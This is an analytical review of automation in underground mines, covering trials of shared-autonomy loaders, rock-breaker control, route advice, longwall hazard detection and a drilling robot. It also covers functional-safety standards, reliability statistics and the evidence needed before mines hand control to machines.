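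Ruiz-del-Solar reports an average of 3.6 attempts per load, but 81 attempts for 30 loads works out to 2.7. Operators driving by radio in such mines usually need two or three, so the loader matched them if the average was 2.7 and did somewhat worse if it was 3.6.

The second trial, in a German potash mine, tested all six steps on a loader with a 14-ton bucket. The mine uses the room-and-pillar method, in which crews leave columns of rock to hold up the roof. The loader completed seven of eight loads and aborted the other with an alarm while pulling back. It averaged 11.3 tons, 79 percent of what an expert operator loaded in the same area, so it would need about 26 percent more trips to move the same amount of rock. By comparison, manual loaders at Kiruna had an advantage of less than 2 percent over loaders that people filled remotely.

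Eight loads are also too few to establish reliability, since seven successes are statistically compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 47 percent to over 99 percent. The researchers have been adjusting the system since November 2024 to meet the mine's production targets, and Ruiz-del-Solar thought there was a good chance the mine would adopt it.

These trials give more evidence about the machine's digging than about how it shares the work with a person. The main attraction of the design is the operator time it could save. If an operator now spends a minute filling each bucket, and only one load in eight needed a minute of help, the operator's average time would fall to 7.5 seconds per load. Ruiz-del-Solar does not report how often a person had to help, how long the help took or whether the operator could finish the job. A test of shared autonomy would have to measure those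 things with one operator serving several loaders.

### Learned control of rock breakers

Some of the same group have been working on the fixed hydraulic hammers that break rock at the ore passes. One remote operator looks after several hammers but can drive only one at a time. Loaders cannot tip their rock if boulders completely block the steel grate over the ore pass. Leiva, Canales and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints*, tried to automate one part of the job, moving the hammer to a chosen position.

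This is hard because mines do not want anyone to modify machines already in production. Most hammers have no sensors to measure the arm's position, and different models respond differently to the same command. For simplicity, some mines use a fixed set of commands for each joint, which makes fine movements difficult.

The researchers recorded about 68 minutes of a person driving the arm. They used this data to train a model that predicts where the arm will be next, given its recent positions and commands. They then trained a controller using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. They ran this training on the learned model, so the controller's early mistakes could not damage a machine.

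The researchers tested the controller on a mini-excavator fitted with a small hammer, not in a working mine. The best version consistently placed the hammer within 12 centimetres of its target and worked on the real machine without further adjustment. The researchers consider that accuracy sufficient to break rocks, since the chisel is 4 centimetres wide. That seems reasonable for the middle of a large boulder, but an error of three chisel widths could matter near an edge.

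Placing the hammer is only part of the operator's work. A person or another system still has to choose the rock and the point to strike, then check that the rock has broken. An earlier project automated the breaking movement on the same mini-excavator. In a mine, hammers wear out quickly and crews often replace parts, so the arm may respond differently from the one in the training data. Sixty-eight minutes is short enough that a mine could record new data after a major repair, but someone would have to notice the need.

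### Route advice for shuttle-car drivers

Pollard (2026), in *Human-Centered AI for Safe Shuttle Car Routing in Underground Room-and-Pillar Coal Mines*, instead leaves the choice of route to the driver. His software recommends a route between the continuous miner and the feeder, where the shuttle car unloads. Drivers can report blockages and look up which factors influenced the recommendation.

Real route data were not readily available, so Pollard trained the software on 16,800 artificial examples based on the knowledge of people who do the work. The examples cover one layout with seven faces and three shuttle cars. Six participants tried the software in a browser simulation, then tried an improved version in a second session. Their average response time fell from 37.3 to 32.8 seconds per task, and average errors per person fell from 0.67 to 0.17. Some of that improvement may have come from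 practice, because the same six people took part both times.

The participants followed the recommended route 91.8 percent of the time in the first session and 99.3 percent in the second. Excluding confirmed mistakes and their corrections, agreement was 100 percent in both. Pollard treats agreement as a good sign, but because nobody deliberately overruled the software, the sessions could not show whether a driver would reject a bad recommendation. The ability to do so is the main reason for leaving the decision to a person. A better test would include some bad recommendations.

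Pollard acknowledges that the software fits its training routes too closely and is poor at planning complicated detours round blockages that were not in its training data. A driver who knows the mine needs little advice when the usual route is open, so advice would be most useful for these detours, which the software handles worst.

### Watching a longwall for hazards

At an automated longwall, the remaining crew works close to large moving machines. In *From 3D Perception to Safety Reasoning*, Ranasinghe, Raval and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses a laser scanner and camera to monitor for danger. It labels people, roof supports, the cutting machine and the conveyor in a three-dimensional picture and tracks how they move.

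The researchers tested it against 115 hazard scenarios. Fixed rules, such as a minimum distance between a person and a machine, covered 57 percent of them. Adding a language model that interprets the whole scene raised this to 76 percent, and giving the model records of earlier hazards raised it to 93 percent. The model runs on local hardware because mines restrict what data may leave the site and connections underground are unreliable.

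Much of the improvement presumably came from situations that a distance rule would miss, such as a worker who repeatedly goes near running machinery. At 93 percent coverage, the system still missed about eight scenarios, and coverage doesn't measure false alarms.

The researchers combined scans of real mine roadways with objects they had placed there and a simulated longwall. This let them create dangerous situations without endangering anyone, and the scans kept some of the untidiness of a real tunnel. But a simulated longwall contains only the dust, damage and behaviour that its designers thought to include. The results justify a trial in which the system runs alongside a mine's existing safeguards and its warnings are compared with what the crew saw, but they do not justify removing any of those safeguards.

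### A drilling robot that braces itself

*Stinger Robot* (Liu, Santas Moreu and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a small drilling robot for narrow, abandoned mines. Drill rigs are heavy partly because a drill pushes back on whatever holds it. This robot instead braces itself by pressing three legs against the tunnel walls. It extends each leg until a force sensor registers contact, pushes harder until the force stays above a set level, and then starts to drill. It moves from one stage to the next without needing a person's approval, and stops if the load on a leg becomes too great.

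The robot has drilled only in simulation, where its central leg carried 1,000 newtons, the most that leg's actuator can push. In the physical test, researchers held the robot inside a wooden frame, extended its legs and let go, and it stayed in place. It has not yet had to brace itself against rock or withstand the vibration of a real drill.

The walls of an abandoned mine may be much less firm than a wooden frame. A force sensor can show that a leg is pressing hard against something, but not whether it is solid rock or a loose slab. A robot that relied on force alone could drill from an unsafe position or bring down the slab. Losing a robot this way might be acceptable, but not if people worked nearby. Liu and colleagues plan to test their robot in mines.

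### Inputs unlike the training data

Software that learns from examples works best in situations similar to those examples. Researchers call situations that differ too much "out of distribution". Ruiz-del-Solar considers this dependence on examples a basic limitation of most AI methods, because nobody can collect examples of everything that might happen. Underground, an out-of-distribution situation could involve a draw point flooded with mud, a machine with a replacement part or a person lying down instead of standing.

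More training data helps, but it will still contain few examples of rare events. Shared autonomy lets a person handle unfamiliar cases, provided the machine detects that it needs help. If a loader fails on one load in eight and detects nine out of ten failures, one load in 80 will go wrong without a request for help. A half-empty bucket does little harm, and the scale will show it. The same rate of undetected failures would be unacceptable in a system that has to detect people.

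Ranasinghe and colleagues try to catch unfamiliar objects by measuring how uncertain their software is. For each small block of space, the software gives a probability p for each label, such as person, roof support or conveyor. The uncertainty is the entropy of those probabilities:

H = −Σ p ln p

If the software chooses among four labels and gives one a probability of 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, the uncertainty, H, is about 0.17. If it gives each label 25 percent, H reaches its maximum of 1.39. The system groups neighbouring blocks with high uncertainty and flags them as a possible hazard, even though it has no label for the object. The researchers report examples in which this helped.

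The method catches only cases in which the software has low confidence. A learned system can also give a wrong answer with high confidence, for example by labeling a dust-covered person as part of the wall with 97 percent probability. H is then low, so the system raises no alarm. Workers therefore also need a safeguard that does not depend on the same picture, such as a tag that each worker carries or a gate that keeps people out.

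An operator who responds to a request for help may also misjudge the situation. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tele-Traversability* that a remote operator and a robot can disagree about whether ground is passable because they have different information. The robot measures the ground directly, while the operator sees a delayed and incomplete picture but may have more experience. A request for help should therefore include the robot's estimate and the uncertainty in that estimate. Otherwise the operator may overrule a correct warning or trust a wrong one.

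A person can easily sort out some situations that are unfamiliar to a robot. In the DARPA final, a robot from the winning team kept colliding with a suspended wall that gave way slightly and then swung back, according to Popular Science's *These robots are DARPA’s hope for the future of cave warfare*. A simple rule, such as stopping and asking for help after two failed attempts, would limit the damage in such cases without the robot having to understand them.

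### The comparison with driverless cars

Ruiz-del-Solar used driverless cars to argue that mines should not count on full autonomy soon. In 2005, five vehicles completed a driverless race organized by DARPA, and companies then invested billions of dollars in the technology. Twenty years later, he wrote, it was still used mainly in a few cities, including San Francisco and Phoenix. The cars needed normal traffic, detailed laser scans of their routes and constant human supervision from a central station.

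His list of cities describes early 2025, and driverless taxis may spread much further without settling how much autonomy mining machines should have. The three conditions he names matter more, and they are much easier to meet on a haul route. A mine has a map of its tunnels, a control room and a zone closed to other traffic, which no taxi company can have on a city street. El Teniente's loaders were hauling ore by themselves a year before those five vehicles finished the race.

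A taxi service that needs human supervision has not necessarily failed. If the people at the central station mainly respond to occasional queries from the cars, they are doing roughly what Ruiz-del-Solar wants loader operators to do. A successful service run this way would support his case for shared autonomy, and success would count against his case only if the cars no longer needed those people.

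The comparison with driverless cars is least useful for digging, drilling and bolting, because a car has to avoid touching anything except the road, while these machines have to push into rock whose strength is not visible. Work on driverless taxis could produce better scanners and ways of detecting people, which mines could use, but it would do little to improve how a loader fills its bucket.

Mines also have much less data to learn from. Few underground loaders and trucks are automated, and those that are work in different kinds of rock for companies that have little reason to share their records. Ruiz-del-Solar also notes that contracts often forbid outsiders to modify the machines, which makes it harder for researchers to test new software. Mines could ease both problems by recording failed loads as well as successful ones and by negotiating the right to share those records when they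 buy the machines.

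## How much reliability evidence a handover of control needs

How much evidence a mine needs before it hands over control depends on who could be hurt when the machine fails. A loader that fills seven buckets out of eight, like the one in the German potash mine, can be useful, but the same failure rate is unacceptable in a system that detects people.

### From a hazard to a permitted failure rate

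Functional safety is the engineering discipline of setting a limit on how often a protective function may fail and proving that the function meets it. For example, a mine might use a laser barrier that stops every driverless loader when a person crosses into the loaders' zone. If the barrier stops the loaders when nobody is there, the mine loses some production. If a fault makes it keep signalling that the tunnel is empty, nobody may notice until a person walks through. Engineers call this second kind of fault a dangerous failure, and the limit applies only to dangerous failures.

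The permitted rate of dangerous failure depends on how badly the hazard could hurt someone, how often people come near it and whether they could get out of the way. Two international standards divide the permitted rates into bands. The bands are called safety integrity levels (SIL) in IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and performance levels (PL) in ISO 13849, which covers machinery.

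| Average hours between dangerous failures | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | – | PL a |
| 100,000 to 333,000 | SIL 1 | PL b |
| 333,000 to 1 million | SIL 1 | PL c |
| 1 million to 10 million | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10 million to 100 million | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 100 million to 1 billion | SIL 4 | – |

These rates apply to functions that act continuously or more than once a year. For a function that acts less often, IEC 61508 limits the chance that it fails when needed. At SIL 1 that chance is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and each higher level divides both figures by ten.

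To show that a barrier belongs in SIL 2, manufacturers add up known failure rates for its components, allow for duplicate parts and self-tests, and follow rules for writing and checking the software, rather than running the barrier for a million hours. This approach works well for worn relays and broken cables but not for design mistakes. According to a passage of IEC 61508 that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, failures caused by faulty specifications, software or operator displays "cannot usually be quantified".

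The two researchers also warn that reliable components do not make a whole system safe. More reliable brakes, for example, would not have helped the workers boarding the two stranded trucks when the trucks moved.

### What a clean record proves

A mine could try to rely on its loaders' operating record instead. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

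e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/T

Showing that the rate is below one in a million hours therefore takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure. Ten loaders that each run 6,000 hours a year would need 50 years. If one dangerous failure occurs in that time, the equation becomes e^(−λT)(1 + λT) = 0.05, and the required operating time rises to about 4.74 million hours, or 79 years for the ten loaders.

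Even a good machine could easily fail this test. If the true failure rate were one in three million hours, three times better than required, the loaders would have only a 37 percent chance of running for three million hours without a failure. For a 95 percent chance, the true rate would have to be about one in 58 million hours.

Pooling records from many mines would be faster. The 1,243 underground loaders and trucks in GlobalData's latest count could log three million hours in about five months if each ran 6,000 hours a year. But the machines run different software in different mines, and some may still have drivers.

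The operating hours also have to test the function whose reliability is in question. A loader with a broken person detector can run for years in an empty tunnel without injuring anyone, so the lack of reported injuries from semi-autonomous loaders is weak evidence that they can detect people.

### Counting the people who enter

For a closed zone, it is more useful to count entries than hours:

hazard rate = entries per year × chance that the barrier fails to stop the loaders

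Suppose people enter a zone 500 times a year to clear draw points, recover loaders and take samples, and the barrier fails to stop the loaders once in 10,000 entries. Someone will then be in the zone with moving loaders once every 20 years on average. If one in ten of those encounters were fatal, one mine could expect a death every 200 years, and 50 such mines could expect one every four years. These figures are assumptions, but they show how a design can look safe at one mine and still kill people across the industry.

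Dynamic zones, whose boundaries move with the work, could greatly increase the number of entries. If crews crossed a boundary 5,000 times a year, the same barrier would leave someone among moving loaders every two years. Bringing that back to once in 20 years would require a barrier that fails only once in 100,000 crossings.

Reliability also depends on maintenance, because a broken sensor may go unnoticed until someone tests it. If a sensor has a dangerous failure rate of λ per hour and the mine tests it every τ hours, the average chance that it is broken when needed is about λτ/2. At one dangerous failure per million hours, that chance is about one in 230 with yearly testing and about one in 2,700 with monthly testing.

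### Tests that take weeks

A run of 30,000 entries without a failure would support a failure rate of one in 10,000, but at 500 entries a year it would take 60 years. A test rig that interrupted the beam once a minute could run 30,000 tests in three weeks without endangering anyone.

However, 30,000 identical trials in clean air provide little evidence of how the barrier performs in dust. Testers should concentrate on the worst conditions the barrier will face, such as a dirty lens, a weak radio signal or a person crawling. They should also test the loader's brakes with a full bucket on the steepest, wettest part of the route, because the loader could slide even if the barrier sends the stop command in time.

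Redundancy reduces the evidence each barrier needs. If two barriers each miss one entry in 100 and fail independently, both will miss the same entry only once in 10,000. About 300 trials without a failure would support the one-in-100 figure for each barrier. But if one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, such as dust on two identical scanners, the pair will miss about one entry in 1,700. A scanner and a radio tag that workers carry are less likely to fail for the same reason.

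In fault injection, testers cause a fault on purpose and check that the machine responds safely. ISO 17757, the international standard for autonomous mining machines, describes many faults they could try. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick's summary, these include vibration knocking a sensor out of line, an overloaded processor recognizing an object too late, and someone loading the wrong version of the map. The standard requires the machine to remain in a safe state if its position data, map or communications become unreliable. Testers can check each case by blocking a scanner, loading an old map or cutting the network while the loader is moving.

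The code of practice *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015) recommends commissioning in a suitable area, such as one the mine has isolated. It calls for tests of the safety systems, the machine's performance and how the parts work together. Under the code, mines should document every result and be able to trace it to the version of the system they tested.

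### Handing over in stages

The same code advises mines to start small and build up gradually. According to AMSJ's *New guidelines published for autonomous mining*, a guideline from the Global Mining Guidelines Group (GMG), an industry body, similarly describes a progression from no automation, through a mixed fleet, to full autonomy.

A mine also needs rules for returning to an earlier stage. The Western Australian code only notes that restricted modes may be appropriate after some non-critical events. The table shows how a mine might hand over bucket filling, using example figures.

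| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|
| The operator fills the bucket while the software records what it would have done | Engineers can explain every important difference | – |
| The loader fills the bucket while an operator watches only that loader | 3,000 loads in a row without an unreported failure | Any unreported failure that could have caused damage |
| One operator answers requests from three loaders | Operators answer within the time limit, even on bad shifts | Requests regularly pass to a second operator |
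| One operator looks after more loaders | – | A major software update, a new type of rock or a sharp rise in requests |

The 3,000 loads would show that unreported failures occur in fewer than about one load in 1,000. A loader that fills a bucket every four minutes would take 200 working hours to complete them.

Before the trial starts, the mine should write down what would make it return control to human operators. Managers who have already moved the operators to other jobs will be tempted to explain a failure away.

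None of these stages allows people into the zone while the loaders are running. Letting people in would require evidence about barriers, brakes and the detection of people, which can't be obtained by measuring how well a loader fills buckets.

### Why old evidence loses its value

The 3/T rule assumes that the machine and its working conditions stay the same. If the manufacturer changes the software every six months, ten loaders will log only 30,000 hours on each version. Even if no dangerous failures occurred in those hours, the record would show only that they happen less than once every 10,000 hours on average. GMG's 2020 guideline on functional safety warned that software changes can affect how a system operates, Mining Magazine reported.

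Retesting everything after each update would be slow. The mine can avoid much of it by keeping the protective functions in a separate system that updates to the driving software do not change, so that most of the evidence about that system remains valid. Albus and colleagues recommended a separate safety system in their 1989 reference model for mine automation. It would have redundant sensors and its own model of the surroundings, and the safety and control systems would regularly test each other.

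Evidence also loses value when the machine moves to different ground. A braking test on dry rock does not show how a loader will stop on wet clay, and a bucket-filling record from a potash mine is weak evidence for a copper mine. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a 2020 guideline in which the New South Wales regulator warns mines against expanding the use of autonomous machines without managing the new risks.

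Learned components are harder to assess, because nobody can calculate a trained network's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. The network can make mistakes even when every part is working. GMG's 2020 guideline excludes perception systems and artificial intelligence. The group's *System Safety for Autonomous Mining* (2021), as Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe it, explains that functional safety is not sufficient for machine learning and calls for a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the whole system is safe enough for a particular use.

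A new international standard, ISO's *Earth moving machinery*, may eventually help. Now a committee draft, it deals with machines that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. It would also apply to existing systems adapted for conditions their designers did not envisage. It excludes machines that continue to learn after development, so a mine could not use it to justify a loader that changed its own behaviour in service. A separate working draft, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery*, proposes using human-factors techniques to assess automated systems that replace or assist an operator.

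### When stopping is not safe

Most protective functions stop the machine. The Western Australian code defines a safe state more broadly, as a condition in which a hazardous event is unlikely, whether the equipment is running or shut down. Some underground machines need to finish a movement or keep running to reach that state.

On a longwall, each roof support lowers itself, moves forward and presses up against the roof again. If the system stops while a support is down, that part of the roof has less support, so letting the support finish its movement may be safer. A bolting machine that stops halfway through a row may be stranded under unsupported roof. If it can safely back out to the last finished row of bolts before shutting down, nobody will have to walk under unsupported roof to recover it.

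Different machines have to respond to gas in different ways. Ventilation fans normally have to keep running, because methane can build up without fresh air. The coal-cutting machine has to stop and lose its electrical power, because a spark could ignite the gas. A diesel loader has to shut off its engine as well as stop moving, because a running engine can ignite methane.

If a charging robot breaks down beside charged holes, somebody may have to work next to the explosives to recover it. Backup power could let the robot retreat, but it must not drag a connected hose or detonator lead out of the hole. The mine should plan and practise this recovery before using live explosives.

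A failure that only stops the machines can still put people in danger. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, describes a workshop on automated longwalls. Participants noted that a network failure could halt remote operation and bring people back to the face, near dust and moving equipment.

False stops therefore raise the hazard rate by adding entries. Suppose people made 250 of the 500 yearly entries in the earlier example to restart loaders that had stopped unnecessarily. Eliminating those stops would halve the hazard rate without any change to the barrier. A more sensitive detector could make the mine less safe if it caused many more false stops.

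### Four ways to look for hazards

Engineers can set a permitted failure rate only for hazards they have identified. Hassall and colleagues compared four methods of identifying them at three one-day workshops in 2021. The workshops covered driverless trucks at a surface mine, an automated longwall and a remotely operated coal-processing plant. At each workshop, eight or nine people from the industry tried all four methods.

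| Method | How it works | What it found on the longwall | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification (HAZID) | People list unwanted events, causes and consequences | With fewer people at the face, nobody may notice smoke or a burst hose | Depends on experience, so it is harder to use on new systems |
| Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) | People ask how each component could fail | A network failure could send people back to the face | Participants struggled to apply it to human behaviour |
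| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | People draw who controls what, then ask what happens if a command is missing, wrong, early or late | Stopping the conveyor but not the cutting machine would make a coal spill worse | Unfamiliar, and the hardest to learn |
| Strategies analysis for enhancing resilience (SAfER) | People ask what operators need to notice and how they might respond, including by guessing | An operator might guess which roof support to move | No workshop completed it |

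Participants gave SAfER the highest score for effectiveness, 3.96 out of 5, followed by STPA at 3.83, HAZID at 3.78 and FMECA at 3.70. These differences are too small to show which method is most effective. HAZID was the easiest to learn. The researchers have no post-workshop surveys from the truck group, so at most 17 people rated the methods after trying them.

Nobody checked the study's results against a list of known hazards, so the number each method missed is unknown. The choice of scope may matter as much as the method. The longwall workshop formally excluded methane explosions, but participants using HAZID and FMECA listed gas ignition anyway.

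In the truck workshop, participants used STPA to consider what could happen when someone tries to suspend a truck before approaching it. They gave high priority to the possibility that the person might press the wrong button or misread the mode lights and wrongly assume that the truck was safe. This closely resembles the December 2019 incident, in which workers who had not noticed the mode lights approached trucks that could still move. The participants may have known about that incident, so the resemblance does not prove that STPA would have predicted it.

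Hassall and colleagues suggest combining the methods, starting with a diagram of who controls what. A team would then use HAZID for an existing system, or a mixture of STPA and FMECA for a new one, and finish with a refined version of SAfER that also ranks the risks. They had not yet tested this combination. Burgess-Limerick and Haight, in *Lessons for the safe implementation of automation in mining*, also recommend supplementing conventional methods with analyses of people's tasks and the whole system.

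### What the rules require

Mines have many rules to choose from. According to Mining Magazine, GMG complained in 2020 that it was unclear which functional safety standards applied to autonomous mining.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Supervision | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 17757 | Second edition (2019), which ISO confirmed in 2024 | The machine must alert its supervisor if its perception system falls below the minimum | A risk assessment, and performance levels for safety-related controls |
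| Western Australian code | Published in 2015 and still on the regulator's website | Mines must document that staff are competent | Commissioning tests, and a plan for the regulator |
| GMG guidelines | Voluntary guidance from 2019 and 2020 | Alarms should have an order of priority | Functional safety for predictable components |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Autonomous mobile machines need a supervisory function where relevant | Outside assessment of some safety functions that use machine learning |

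According to ISO, ISO 17757 covers surface and underground machines but generally excludes remote control. Its second edition requires a way to prevent a single human error from switching a machine's mode. It leaves the perception system's minimum performance to the risk assessment, so two mines could set different minimums for similar loaders.

Under the Western Australian code, mines with autonomous machines should be at least as safe as could reasonably be expected without them, even if communications fail. A court can use the code to decide what was reasonably practicable, though the code is not the whole of the law. It covers most underground mines but not coal mines, where stopping can be especially complicated. It also excludes remote operations centres, where many supervisors work.

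The code relies on a 1994 mining safety law, but the state introduced new work health and safety laws for mines in March 2022. WorkSafe Western Australia's web page *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, last updated in February 2025, still describes the code in terms of the old law, so a mine should ask the regulator how the code now applies.

The code required mines to report a machine that moved without a command or failed to stop, but not one that failed to start. Uncommanded movement and failure to stop are the right failures to count. If mines also reported operating hours, the regulator could calculate how often these failures happen.

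Under GMG's 2020 guideline, mines should plan how to stop autonomous operations and approach the machines in an emergency, according to Safe to Work's *GMG releases functional safety guidelines for autonomous mining*. Such a plan is useful because someone will eventually have to approach a machine that stopped unexpectedly.

The EU Machinery Regulation applies to manufacturers that place machines on the European market. If an autonomous mobile machine needs a supervisory function, that function must show the supervisor accurately how the machine is operating and warn of danger. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive. The supervisor can use the function to start or stop the machine remotely or move it to a safe position. A manufacturer could meet these requirements and still sell the machine to a mine that gives one supervisor too many machines to watch.

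### Proof that the human fallback works

Many safeguards depend on a person noticing a problem and acting in time. Standards require much less evidence of that person's reliability than of an automatic barrier's.

ISO 19014, a functional safety standard for earth-moving machines, does not allow warnings that depend on a human reaction to have a performance level, so a manufacturer cannot count an alarm as if it were an automatic brake. However, the standard's risk assessment considers whether an operator could react and avoid the hazard. An optimistic assumption about the operator can lower the performance level the machine has to meet.

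Under IEC 61508, a person can be part of a safety system, but the standard does not cover human-factors requirements in detail. British Columbia's mining code makes people who enter commands into an autonomous system responsible for doing so safely. Government guidance extends this responsibility to people who survey the area or restart stopped equipment. The code and guidance assign responsibility but do not establish how often those people will make mistakes.

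A mine can measure how reliably its operators respond to unexpected failures. If they respond correctly to 29 realistic ones in a row, the mine can be 95 percent confident that they would miss fewer than one in ten failures of that kind. Showing with the same confidence that they would miss fewer than one in 100 would take 299 correct responses in a row. The tests would have to include night shifts, busy periods and operators looking after several machines, because tests in a quiet simulator would probably give a better result than the mine would see in practice.

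Driverless cars show what can happen when a company relies on a supervisor without enough evidence. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, US investigators found that its operator had not been watching the road. They also criticized Uber for failing to deal with its operators' complacency, as Hassall and colleagues report.

Two reasons support demanding millions of hours of evidence from a machine, even though drivers never had to provide it. Gareth Topham of the mining company Rio Tinto argued in International Mining that because people deal with unexpected situations every day, a mine that removes them has to show that the technical replacement reduces the risk as far as reasonably possible. Software can also repeat the same mistake on every loader at once, whereas drivers usually make their mistakes separately.

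An automated loader, however, has no driver to injure, so a mine could reasonably accept more scraped walls from it than from a manned one if nobody else were nearby. NSW Resources' *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* points out that automation reduces the risk to some workers but exposes others to different risks. The mine should demand the strongest evidence for the functions that protect those other workers, whether a sensor or a supervisor performs them. If it cannot show that a supervisor would notice a danger in time, it should calculate the risk as if nobody were watching.
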